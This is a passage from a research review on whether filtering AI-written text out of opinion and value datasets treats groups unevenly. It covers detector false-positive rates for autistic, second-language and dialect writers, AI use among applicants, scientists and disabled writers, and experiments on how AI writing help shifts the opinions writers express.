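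The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. The likely-autistic writers' posts were shorter on average, and the detector was more likely to flag short posts, whoever wrote them. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on exactly 300 words from each of 33,216 longer posts. The gap remained, at 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for other features of the posts, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the likely-autistic group.

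The 50% increase amounts to only about five extra flags per thousand posts. Some people in the autism forums are not autistic and some in the general forums are, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. But the posts date from 2010 to 2024, so a few of the flagged ones may have been AI-generated.

Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts, so more predictable writing does not explain the gap in the detector's results.

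The RoBERTa detector in Park and colleagues' study is from the same 2019 OpenAI family. It flagged 93.1% of their documents, compared with less than 2% of these Reddit posts. Academic prose and Reddit posts are very different, but a gap this wide suggests that the two teams also set up the tool differently. A false positive rate therefore applies to a detector at a particular threshold on a particular kind of text, and developers can infer very little from the detector's name alone.

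### Carefully built and commercial detectors

Hao, who works for ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, argues that people overreacted to the 2023 findings. He cites two 2024 studies by Jiang and colleagues, who used a large set of test essays and found that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. ETS has an interest in showing that detection works, but the result is plausible because a testing organisation has many genuine essays by second-language writers, all on known questions, and can use them to train and check its detector.

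These conditions don't exist on the web, where Hao says detection is still an unsolved problem. In his tests, detectors trained on essays from several older GPT models also did poorly on essays from GPT-5. Training on essays from all the models together fixed this.

Text length may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. This is Turnitin's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the poor results on short messages.

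Independent tests of current commercial detectors have found very few false positives. The two best-known detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, label a text as human, AI or mixed. In the strongest result, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues add that neither page was among the 1,593 that the open version of Pangram had flagged, so a company's free and paid detectors can behave very differently.

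This sample also puts an upper limit on how biased Pangram 4 is likely to be on web pages of ordinary length. If a group wrote 1% of the pages, or about 200, Pangram flagged at most two of them. The sample provides almost no evidence about much smaller groups. Documents labelled African American English made up about 0.1% of C4 before its blocklist was applied, and the same share of this sample would be about 20 pages.

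Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) also found no false positives from either detector on 200 human texts. Those texts came from a public benchmark that the companies could have used to tune their detectors.

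*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports low false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A developer who wants to keep out any AI text would be tempted to count them too.

Flags on recent text are harder to judge. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but they calculated this link on originals and AI rewrites together. Since Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, greater use of AI seems to explain theology's higher rate better than the field's style does.

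The two detectors also give different results on the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero gave a different label to 118 of them, and in 108 of those cases it labelled the article human where Pangram had labelled it AI. Some of these could be Pangram's false positives, but many are probably GPTZero's mistakes, since GPTZero also missed more AI text than Pangram in Karr and colleagues' tests.

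People who have a chatbot polish their English run a much greater risk of being flagged. When Karr and colleagues used Google's Gemini to improve the wording of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. These flags are correct under a strict human-only rule, although the ideas are still the author's.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some bias is unavoidable, however good the detector is. The argument uses total variation distance, D, which measures how much one writer's texts differ from AI texts. D is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that the writer produces a text in the set and the probability that the AI does. It is 0 if the writer and the AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the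 same text.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Let β be the chance that it flags an AI text and α the chance that it flags a text by this writer. The difference between these two chances cannot be larger than the largest possible difference, so

β − α ≤ D, and therefore α ≥ β − D.

If a detector catches 90% of AI text and the distance is 0.4, it must wrongly flag at least half of the writer's texts (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5). The developer can lower this figure only by catching less AI text. To keep the writer's false positive rate at 1%, the detector could catch at most 41% of AI text. The same inequality holds for a group's average false positive rate if D is the distance between the group's pooled writing and AI text.

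The proof is correct, but how much it matters depends on how small D is. A bad detector can have a high false positive rate even when D is large, so the 61.3% from 2023 is not necessarily a sign that many second-language writers are close to AI text, as Garland assumes. For example, Desklib flagged people more often than AI on short messages, an error the bound doesn't require.

Low measured error rates, by contrast, imply that D is large, because the inequality also means that D ≥ β − α. Karr and colleagues had Gemini write new abstracts for the 2013 to 2015 articles. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the new abstracts and none of the originals. If those rates are exact, the distance between the pooled human writing and Gemini's was at least 0.974. The bound then gives a minimum false positive rate of only zero. An unusual individual could still write much more like an AI than the group does.

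Distance generally grows with text length, for the same reason that long texts are easier to classify. Two writers who are almost indistinguishable over one sentence may be easy to tell apart over a thousand words. The bound therefore matters most for short texts and for tasks that leave little choice of wording, such as summarising an assigned article. It could matter more for long texts if AI models learn to write more like people.

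Garland's bound applies only to a detector that judges a single finished text. It does not apply to someone who can also look at earlier drafts or talk to the author, because that person has more information.

### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a family during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. The Atlantic then reported that the detector Pangram had labelled all of the story AI-generated except a quotation from another author's poem. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that detection technology was biased. He also rejected the argument that the story was too unlike his earlier work, saying that writers can change and improve over five years.

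The organisers' review ran from 11 October to 11 November, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that they interviewed Kundizeza and analysed the metadata of his drafts. The award stands, and the prize will now require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers. The review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, as quoted in the headline of Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026).

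The weight the flag deserved depends on Pangram's false positive rate for African literary fiction, which none of these tests measured. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stories are AI-written and the detector catches 45 of them. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human stories, almost every flag is correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100, it will flag nine or ten human stories, and about one in six flags will be wrong. The drafts are evidence about this story, so they deserve more weight than a general error rate. But they can't prove that no AI was involved, so the case isn't a confirmed false positive.

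NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that several literary prizes faced AI allegations that year and that all the accused authors were nonwhite. This could reflect bias in the detectors or whose work people chose to check. For example, most winners of a prize for African writing will be Black, so most of the winners flagged in a check of that prize will be too. Separating the two explanations would require running the same detector on winners of many prizes, including stories from before ChatGPT.

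People's suspicions may be biased even where detectors are not. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which Black teenagers in the United States were twice as likely as white and Latino teenagers to report being falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. The detector Desklib flagged Black and white students' essays at almost the same rate, so teachers' judgements may explain more of that gap than detectors do.

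The review of one story took a month. A developer with millions of web pages could not ask each author for drafts, so a human-only rule would have excluded "The Blue Fighter".

### Where the charge of bias still fits

The charge of bias holds for several older and openly available detectors, most clearly on short texts. The retained-share formula estimates how much these errors would change a group's share of the text if it started at 10% and the rest came from the same study's comparison group.

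| Group and text | Detector | Group's text kept | Other text kept | Group's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English, short messages | Desklib | 20% | 35% | 6.0% |
| English learners, school essays | Desklib | 77% | 85% | 9.1% |
| Likely-autistic writers, Reddit posts | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 98.1% | 98.5% | Just under 10% |

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that the best commercial detectors are biased against second-language writers on texts of several hundred words. These studies don't test those detectors on dialect speakers or autistic writers. The small gap for autistic writers comes from a detector made for a model that is now seven years old, and it could be larger or absent with a current detector.

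Short texts are a particular problem for value data, because people often give their opinions in comments of a few sentences. Developers will either lose a lot of human writing by screening these comments or let in AI text by leaving them unscreened.

Before choosing a detector, a developer could follow Garland's advice and test it on known human writing from each group. Text from before ChatGPT is well suited to this, and dated collections of it already exist for many groups. The test should use the same text lengths and thresholds as the real filter. It should also include AI text, because otherwise a detector that flags nothing would look fair.

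## Records of who writes with AI help, including disabled writers

Even a perfect AI detector would exclude more of some groups' writing than others', because some groups write with AI help more often. If one group used AI for 60% of its texts and everyone else used it for 30%, a human-only rule would keep 40% of that group's texts and 70% of everyone else's.

### Applications to a master's programme

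The clearest record comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants each submitted at least five essays, typically 250 to 500 words long. They had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

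The researchers counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labeled it so with high confidence. The share of applicants with at least one such essay was 21.8% in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. In the 2025 cycle, it was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones.

If a developer admitted only people whose essays were all human-written, 61.4% of the domestic applicants would pass, compared with 30.7% of the international ones. Overall, 56.1% of applicants would fail, which implies that about 57% of that year's applicants were international. International applicants would make up only about 40% of those who passed.

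Detector errors do not explain the difference. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, and the researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

Weak English explains at most part of the difference in AI use between international and domestic applicants. AI use hardly varied with scores on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. It also differed less between applicants who did and didn't submit English test scores than between international and domestic applicants. Younger applicants used AI more, so a rule that accepts only human-written text would reject more of them.

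Developers lose more text if they exclude every writer who has an AI-written document than if they exclude only the AI-written documents. In 2025 only 44% of applicants had no AI-written essay, but about 71% of all essays passed, because many applicants used AI for some essays and not others. Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident results raised the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay to 76%.

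People would be a poor substitute for the detector. Five admissions officers judged 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labeled AI-written. They did about as well as someone who, given one AI essay and one human essay, picks the AI essay 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

Applicants used AI even though the programme prohibited it and it probably hurt their chances. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the probability of admission by 1.5 percentage points, though unmeasured differences may account for some of this. Peer reviewers have also ignored a ban. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that more than 21% of the 75,000 reviews for a 2026 AI conference were AI-generated, even though senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names. A developer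 who pays people to write without AI can't rely on their promise alone.

### Country, income and education

Scientific papers show a similar gap between countries. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million papers by counting words that chatbots favour, such as "delves". They used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate p, the share of papers that would contain a word if nobody used AI, and compared it with the actual share, q. The share of papers with AI help, β, must then satisfy

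β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

For example, 50% of abstracts in December 2025 contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, therefore had AI help. Using many words together gives a higher and probably more accurate estimate. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary has not changed much since 2022.

For papers published in 2025, the estimate was 72% for first authors working in countries where English is not the main native language and 37% for those in mainly English-speaking countries. Among the 20 countries with the most papers, South Korea had the highest rate, at 85%, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28%.

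The real gap is probably smaller. The estimate for all papers that year was 77%, higher than the figure for either group, so at least one of those figures must be too low. The formula underestimates AI use most where the listed words were already common, as they were in English-speaking countries. Suppose 95% of AI-assisted papers contain at least one listed word. The formula then detects about 88% of the AI use if 60% of human-written papers also contain one, but only half if 90% do.

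The gap also shrinks when researchers count sentences. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, examined more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The rise was larger at lower-ranked institutions and, on the whole, among less established scientists. A filter that removed only the AI sentences would remove similar shares of sentences from both groups of countries, but it would leave gaps in many papers.

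Some of this writing might not exist without AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) links adopting language models to a 43% to 89% increase in output, depending on the archive, among scholars who probably write English as a second language. Some of them may have been about to publish more anyway. But if AI caused the increase, a corpus that excludes their assisted papers would not gain unassisted ones in their place.

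Income seems to matter less than country. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a selective US university from 2020 to 2024, treating a waived application fee as a sign of low income. In the last application cycle, 22.7% of applicants with a waiver used AI heavily, compared with 18.7% of the others. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI use, so a rule against any AI help would reject both groups at nearly the same rate. This last comparison is shaky because the researchers counted any AI-content score above zero as some use, and even essays from before ChatGPT scored 3% to 5% on average.

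Consumer complaints are closer to value data, since people write them to say that a company has treated them badly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By late 2024, AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 19.9% of the text from areas with fewer university graduates, compared with 17.4% from areas with more. The figure was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere, so keeping only human-written text would slightly raise rural people's share of the complaints. These comparisons are between areas, so they can't show whether the people who used AI had less education.

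The table shows how much a perfect human-only rule would keep, if these estimates of AI use are right.

| Writing | What the rule judges | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Master's applications, 2025 | All of an applicant's essays | International 31%, domestic 61% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | Whole papers | Non-English-speaking countries 28%, English-speaking countries 63% |
| Biomedical papers, 2024 | Single sentences | Non-English-speaking countries 81%, English-speaking countries 83% |
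| Consumer complaints, late 2024 | Amount of text | Areas with fewer graduates 80%, areas with more graduates 83% |
| Consumer complaints, late 2024 | Amount of text | Less urban areas 89%, highly urban areas 82% |

All these writers had a practical reason to want polished English, because they were hoping for a university place, a publication or a refund. Someone who posts an opinion about euthanasia gets no such reward and may not bother with AI. The gaps could therefore be much smaller for moral opinion, particularly where people can write in their first language.

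### Eye-gaze typing and speech devices

Some disabled people use language models because writing each word takes them a long time. People who cannot rely on speech may use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes apps and devices that speak typed text aloud. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites typing speeds as low as 2 words a minute with such tools, while speech can exceed 150. At 2 words a minute, a 100-word comment takes 50 minutes.

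People who can move little except their eyes can type by looking at the keys of an on-screen keyboard. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication*, tested SpeakFaster, a Google system that reduces the number of keys they have to select. The user types only the first letter of each word, for example "ishpitb". A language model uses these letters and the earlier conversation to suggest five sentences, which might include "I saw him play in the bedroom". If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word or replace a wrong word with another that has the same first letter.

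Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis, took part. Both were experienced at typing with their eyes. For comparison, they used their normal keyboard, which already predicted words.

| Participant and task | Normal keyboard, words per minute | SpeakFaster, words per minute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab participant, copying set replies | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
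| Lab participant, writing his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field participant, writing his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

The 46% gain could be chance, because it comes from only about 15 replies. The field participant's gain is less likely to be chance, but it comes from comparing 27 replies to an experimenter against everyday conversations with relatives and carers, and the two kinds of talk may differ.

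The same system helped little when 19 people without disabilities used it to type on phones. They were 13% faster on average when copying replies and 10% slower when writing their own, because reading the suggestions took longer than pressing the keys. For the lab participant, each keystroke took about four times as long as the model took to respond. Most people could follow a human-only rule without losing much speed, but at the speeds in the table, the lab participant would need about 23 minutes instead of 16 to write 100 words of his own.

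Whether his sentences count as AI text depends on how the developer defines the term. If the model suggested exactly the sentence he already had in mind, the result would be identical to one he had typed letter by letter, and no detector could distinguish the two by their wording. A rule based on how he entered the text would reject the sentence, since the model supplied most of the letters.

Other tools supply more of the content, such as *SocializeChat*, a GPT-based system that suggests complete sentences drawing on the user's personal memories. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes a test with 16 older Mandarin speakers who had speech impairments, for example after a stroke. Eleven said the suggestions matched what they wanted to say perfectly or mostly, three said moderately, and two reported some mismatch. The conversations lasted about 15 minutes each, and people may be less critical of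 a suggestion about lunch than of one about religion.

Lab tests often measure speed by having people copy fixed phrases, as *It's Complicated* points out. Such tests can't show whether users manage to express their own opinions. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) provide a longer record of everyday use in *I, Robot?*. Weinberg, who has a speech impairment, types messages on a phone and shows people the screen. He collected seven months of these messages, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on them and then used its suggestions for three months.

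He accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. In 114 of those, he accepted every suggested word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute in messages with accepted suggestions and 31.4 in the others, but speeds varied so much that this is weak evidence of a benefit. He could also type much faster than the men who used eye gaze, so he needed the suggestions less.

Excluding everyone who uses an AI speech tool would discard all 6,564 messages, while judging each message separately would keep about 98% of them. The difference is larger than in the admissions study because Weinberg used AI far more selectively than many of the applicants did.

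### Dyslexic and autistic writers

Dyslexic writers have difficulty with more than spelling. *LaMPost* (2022) describes an email editor, tested with 19 dyslexic adults, that used a language model to outline a message, suggest a subject line and rewrite passages. The tool could help someone start writing, but the model then influenced the text more than a spellchecker does. According to *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), the participants were interested, but the language models of the time were not good enough. The test came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how well current models meet dyslexic writers' needs.

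Autistic people often use chatbots to check tone. An autistic employee might paste in a blunt email and ask for a version that colleagues won't find rude, or ask what a manager meant by a vague reply. *NeuroBridge* (2025) summarises a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred a language model to human colleagues for help with communication at work. They found the model more convenient, neutral and private. Their preference does not show that its advice was better.

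*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT on Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025. Some people used ChatGPT to start tasks or organise scattered thoughts. Others used it to soften messages, including one who wanted "to sound less like an AI". A human-only rule could reject that person's message because ChatGPT helped write it, even though the changes made it sound more human to readers.

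Correctly rejecting AI-assisted posts may remove more autistic people's writing than false flags do. In Chambers and Kelley's study, likely-autistic writers received about five extra flags per thousand posts. If autistic people used AI in one more post per hundred than other people, a perfect detector would reject ten extra posts per thousand.

These studies don't show whether disabled people use AI for writing more than non-disabled people do. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of language models and cites research with blind people, autistic workers and AAC users. But that research consists largely of interviews and personal accounts, which show how people use AI but not how many do. Every post Ma and colleagues collected mentioned ChatGPT, so their sample can't give a rate of use either. To find out, a representative survey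 would have to ask disabled and non-disabled people the same questions about the same kinds of writing.

### Disagreement over AI help

Disabled people disagree about whether AI help is good for them. In 2024 National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), which organised an annual challenge to write a novel in November, said that condemning AI outright had ableist and classist undertones. Many writers objected, including disabled writers who resented the suggestion that they needed AI to write.

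The posts that Ma and colleagues studied show similar disagreements among autistic people. One person wrote that "Autism is not an excuse to plagiarize the work of others". Another agreed that ChatGPT could make life easier but had stopped using it because of its social and environmental effects. If many disabled people refuse AI on principle, a human-only rule would keep their writing and exclude that of disabled people who accept AI. The remaining text could make disabled people seem more opposed to AI than they are.

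Some users had practical doubts. One had come to depend on ChatGPT for every email and called this the "ultimate masking", meaning that it hid their autistic traits to fit other people's expectations. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* cites a study of 61 Reddit communities in which neurodivergent users complained that chatbots' default replies were too neurotypical. Developers who want to learn how autistic people express themselves therefore have reason to be careful with AI-assisted text.

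The usual argument for a human-only rule also applies to disabled writers. Biased suggestions changed people's opinions in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, and a disability doesn't protect against that. Weinberg once accepted a phrase he had not planned to say. But a developer who excludes all assisted text loses the views of the people who write slowest without help, and they may have distinctive opinions on subjects such as care, independence and assisted dying.

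An exception for disabled writers would bring some of those views back, but it would require people to disclose a disability, and perhaps prove it, before their writing could be included. An exception for certain kinds of help would avoid this. For example, a developer could accept text from any writer if a model had only completed words or sentences that the writer had begun.

To apply such an exception, the developer would need a record of which words came from the model. Weinberg's app only counted the suggested words he accepted in each message, but a similar app could probably record the words themselves. Keeping records to prove who wrote something can also change what people are willing to write. While Weinberg was collecting his messages for training, he avoided swear words and certain jokes because he knew the app stored every message.

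## Experiments on whether AI-assisted text keeps the writer's own view

Developers who exclude AI-assisted text lose the opinions of the people who wrote it, but if they include it, they may be training on a model's opinions under those people's names.

Suppose a share *a* of a group writes with AI, their average opinion differs from that of the rest of the group by *v*, and AI help shifts the opinion they express by *b*. Leaving out their text puts the estimate of the group's average opinion off by *a* × *v*, and keeping it puts the estimate off by *a* × *b*. Keeping the text is therefore more accurate if *b* is smaller than *v*, whatever the share of AI users.

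Suppose 40% of a group uses AI, and support for assisted dying is 10 points higher among these users than among the rest of the group. Excluding the AI users' text makes the estimate of the group's support 4 points too low. If AI help adds 3 points to the support they express, including their text makes the estimate only 1.2 points too high.

Experiments can measure b by comparing writing with and without AI help, but v would have to come from surveys. The formula also covers only averages, but AI help can make people's writing more alike without changing the average.

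### Style

AI help clearly affects writing style, even when people try to remove that effect. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants did some tasks alone. For the others, they listed the details, a model wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

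The researchers compared the texts using software that recognises authors by their style. They reported effect sizes, each the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own style (effect size 0.55), but the edited drafts were still much closer to AI text than to the participants' unaided writing (1.43). Participants nevertheless thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did.

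The participants had invented the details to protect their privacy, so they may have cared less about the result than someone writing real vows. A change of style also does limited harm to data about people's values if the text keeps the writer's opinions.

### Cultural detail

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, randomly assigned 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, though the researchers had not told it to favour any culture.

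The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them (1 means identical), an effect size of 0.44. Suggestions moved Indians' essays towards unaided American writing (0.22) more than they moved Americans' essays towards unaided Indian writing (0.12). The significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although each essay appeared in many pairs, so these results are less certain than they look.

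A classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written a leave email 82.9% of the time when the writer had no help, but only 60% of the time when the writer had AI suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. Writers had little reason to mention food or festivals in these emails, so the suggestions seem to have changed more than the choice of subject. Grammar correction does not explain the result, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

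There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices. Three essays by Indians who received AI suggestions named sushi as the favourite food, while none by Indians without suggestions did. The share writing about Christmas was similar, at 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without.

The content of essays about the same festival may matter more for value data. In one of the researchers' examples, an unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, while an AI-assisted one described gifts, family gatherings and happiness. A model could learn from the assisted essay that people enjoy Diwali, but not what the festival means to them.

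### Opinions in the text

An assistant with a built-in opinion can change the position people take. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers set up to argue either for or against social media. Other people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

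Each assistant moved the posts towards its own side, with an effect size of about 0.5. Haste explains only part of this, since the effect was still 0.34 among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of at least five sentences. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

Ordinary assistants also change how readers perceive a writer's opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults responded to political statements, such as that the UK should make Covid-19 vaccination compulsory. For each statement, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected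 their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. If people on both sides seem more extreme, the average opinion may hardly change, but a model trained on the text would overestimate how strongly people disagree. It could also underestimate how angry they are.

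The paragraphs also became more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained less than 3. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because a paragraph that scored unusually low by chance would tend to be followed by one with a higher score.

These ratings measure readers' impressions, and a paragraph written without AI may also poorly reflect what the writer thinks. Participants preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. AI help may therefore have made some opinions clearer.

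*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a shift towards neutrality instead. In its experiment, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model however they liked. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote alone. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it most. Another possible reason the two studies disagree is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position or reasons, whereas some people in this experiment asked it for a whole essay.

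### Writers' own attitudes

AI help can also change what writers think. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants after the writing task. Of those given the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect size was about 0.2 for each assistant, less than half the effect on the posts. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

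That study didn't measure people's attitudes beforehand, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in the second of their autocomplete experiments, which had 1,097 participants. According to Dolan, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position from where they had been weeks earlier, while the control group's did not. In the first experiment, reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had less effect than getting suggestions while writing, so the arguments alone do not explain the change.

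The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured attitudes only in the short term, so the change may not last.

If the AI's influence on the writer's view lasts, assisted text may accurately record what the writer now thinks. Such text would suit a developer who wants people's current opinions, but not one who wants opinions free of AI influence.

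Removing the words that came from the model would not solve the problem, because its suggestions also seem to influence what people write in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 1,291 writing sessions on the social media question and interviewed 19 people who did a similar task. If the assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the person wrote about it in their own words were 65% higher. This may be partly because autocomplete continues what a person has already started to say. But the interviews suggest that the assistant also influenced people's ideas. One person said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without it. Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the AI still affected what they wrote about.

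### Which kinds of help carry most risk

Röttger and colleagues compared several kinds of help directly. The table gives the average change, in either direction, across 20 ratings of the text and its writer.

| What the model worked from | Average change on 100-point scales |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

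Drafting from a rating or notes is therefore riskier than revising a finished paragraph. The list of reasons hardly reduced the change compared with a bare rating, which is surprising because it gave the model much more information about the writer's view. But the 20 ratings include qualities such as clarity, so the table measures more than changes of opinion.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also tested three small commercial models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models often changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude Haiku's version said that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. This was not a pure test of proofreading, because the models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, which may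 have prompted some of the changes. A tool that marks one error at a time would give the writer a better chance to notice such a reversal.

Using a model only for information or advice seems to carry little risk of changing the writer's view. In the experiment on money and happiness, people who used it this way wrote essays similar in content to those written without AI. But they had chosen to use it lightly, so they may have had clearer ideas to begin with.

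The risk that autocomplete changes the view a writer expresses probably depends on whether the writer has already decided what to say. Completing a sentence from the first letters of its words gives an assistant less room to introduce new ideas than suggesting the next argument does. The experiments with slanted assistants tested suggested arguments, so the effects they found are probably larger than those of ordinary autocomplete.

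None of these experiments tested translation. If the author still has the original, a developer can train on that and avoid the question.

### Options between keeping and discarding

Asking writers to confirm that a text reflects their opinion is poorly supported as a safeguard. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and they changed it only 23% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about how AI can distort opinions did not make them edit more often or prefer their own writing. Asking writers to confirm each claim separately might work better, but these studies did not test that.

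A developer could instead ask for the writer's notes or unaided draft. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that stories that began with a human plan lost about half as much diversity in later AI revision as stories that people wrote from an AI plan. When people only gave feedback on AI drafts, the stories were no more diverse than those made entirely by AI. These results suggest that people should contribute before the model does, although diversity in fiction is not the same as accuracy about opinions.

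Notes also take less effort than a full draft. At 2 words a minute, 20 words of notes would take 10 minutes, a fifth of the time needed for a 100-word comment. The writer should make the notes before turning on any AI suggestions. Collecting notes would work for commissioned data, but web pages rarely come with their authors' notes.

Speech could help people who find writing difficult but can talk easily, though it would not help those who rely on typing to communicate. The developer would have to keep the recording or a literal transcript, because a model that tidies the transcript could change its meaning.

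If labels showed what kind of help each writer had, developers could keep proofread text and leave out text that a model drafted. Writers' own declarations may be unreliable, as the admissions essays showed, but software can record the help they had. Agarwal and colleagues tracked which characters in each essay came from the model, which supplied 53% of Indians' text and 42% of Americans'. Such a record would still miss ideas that writers took from suggestions and put in their own words.

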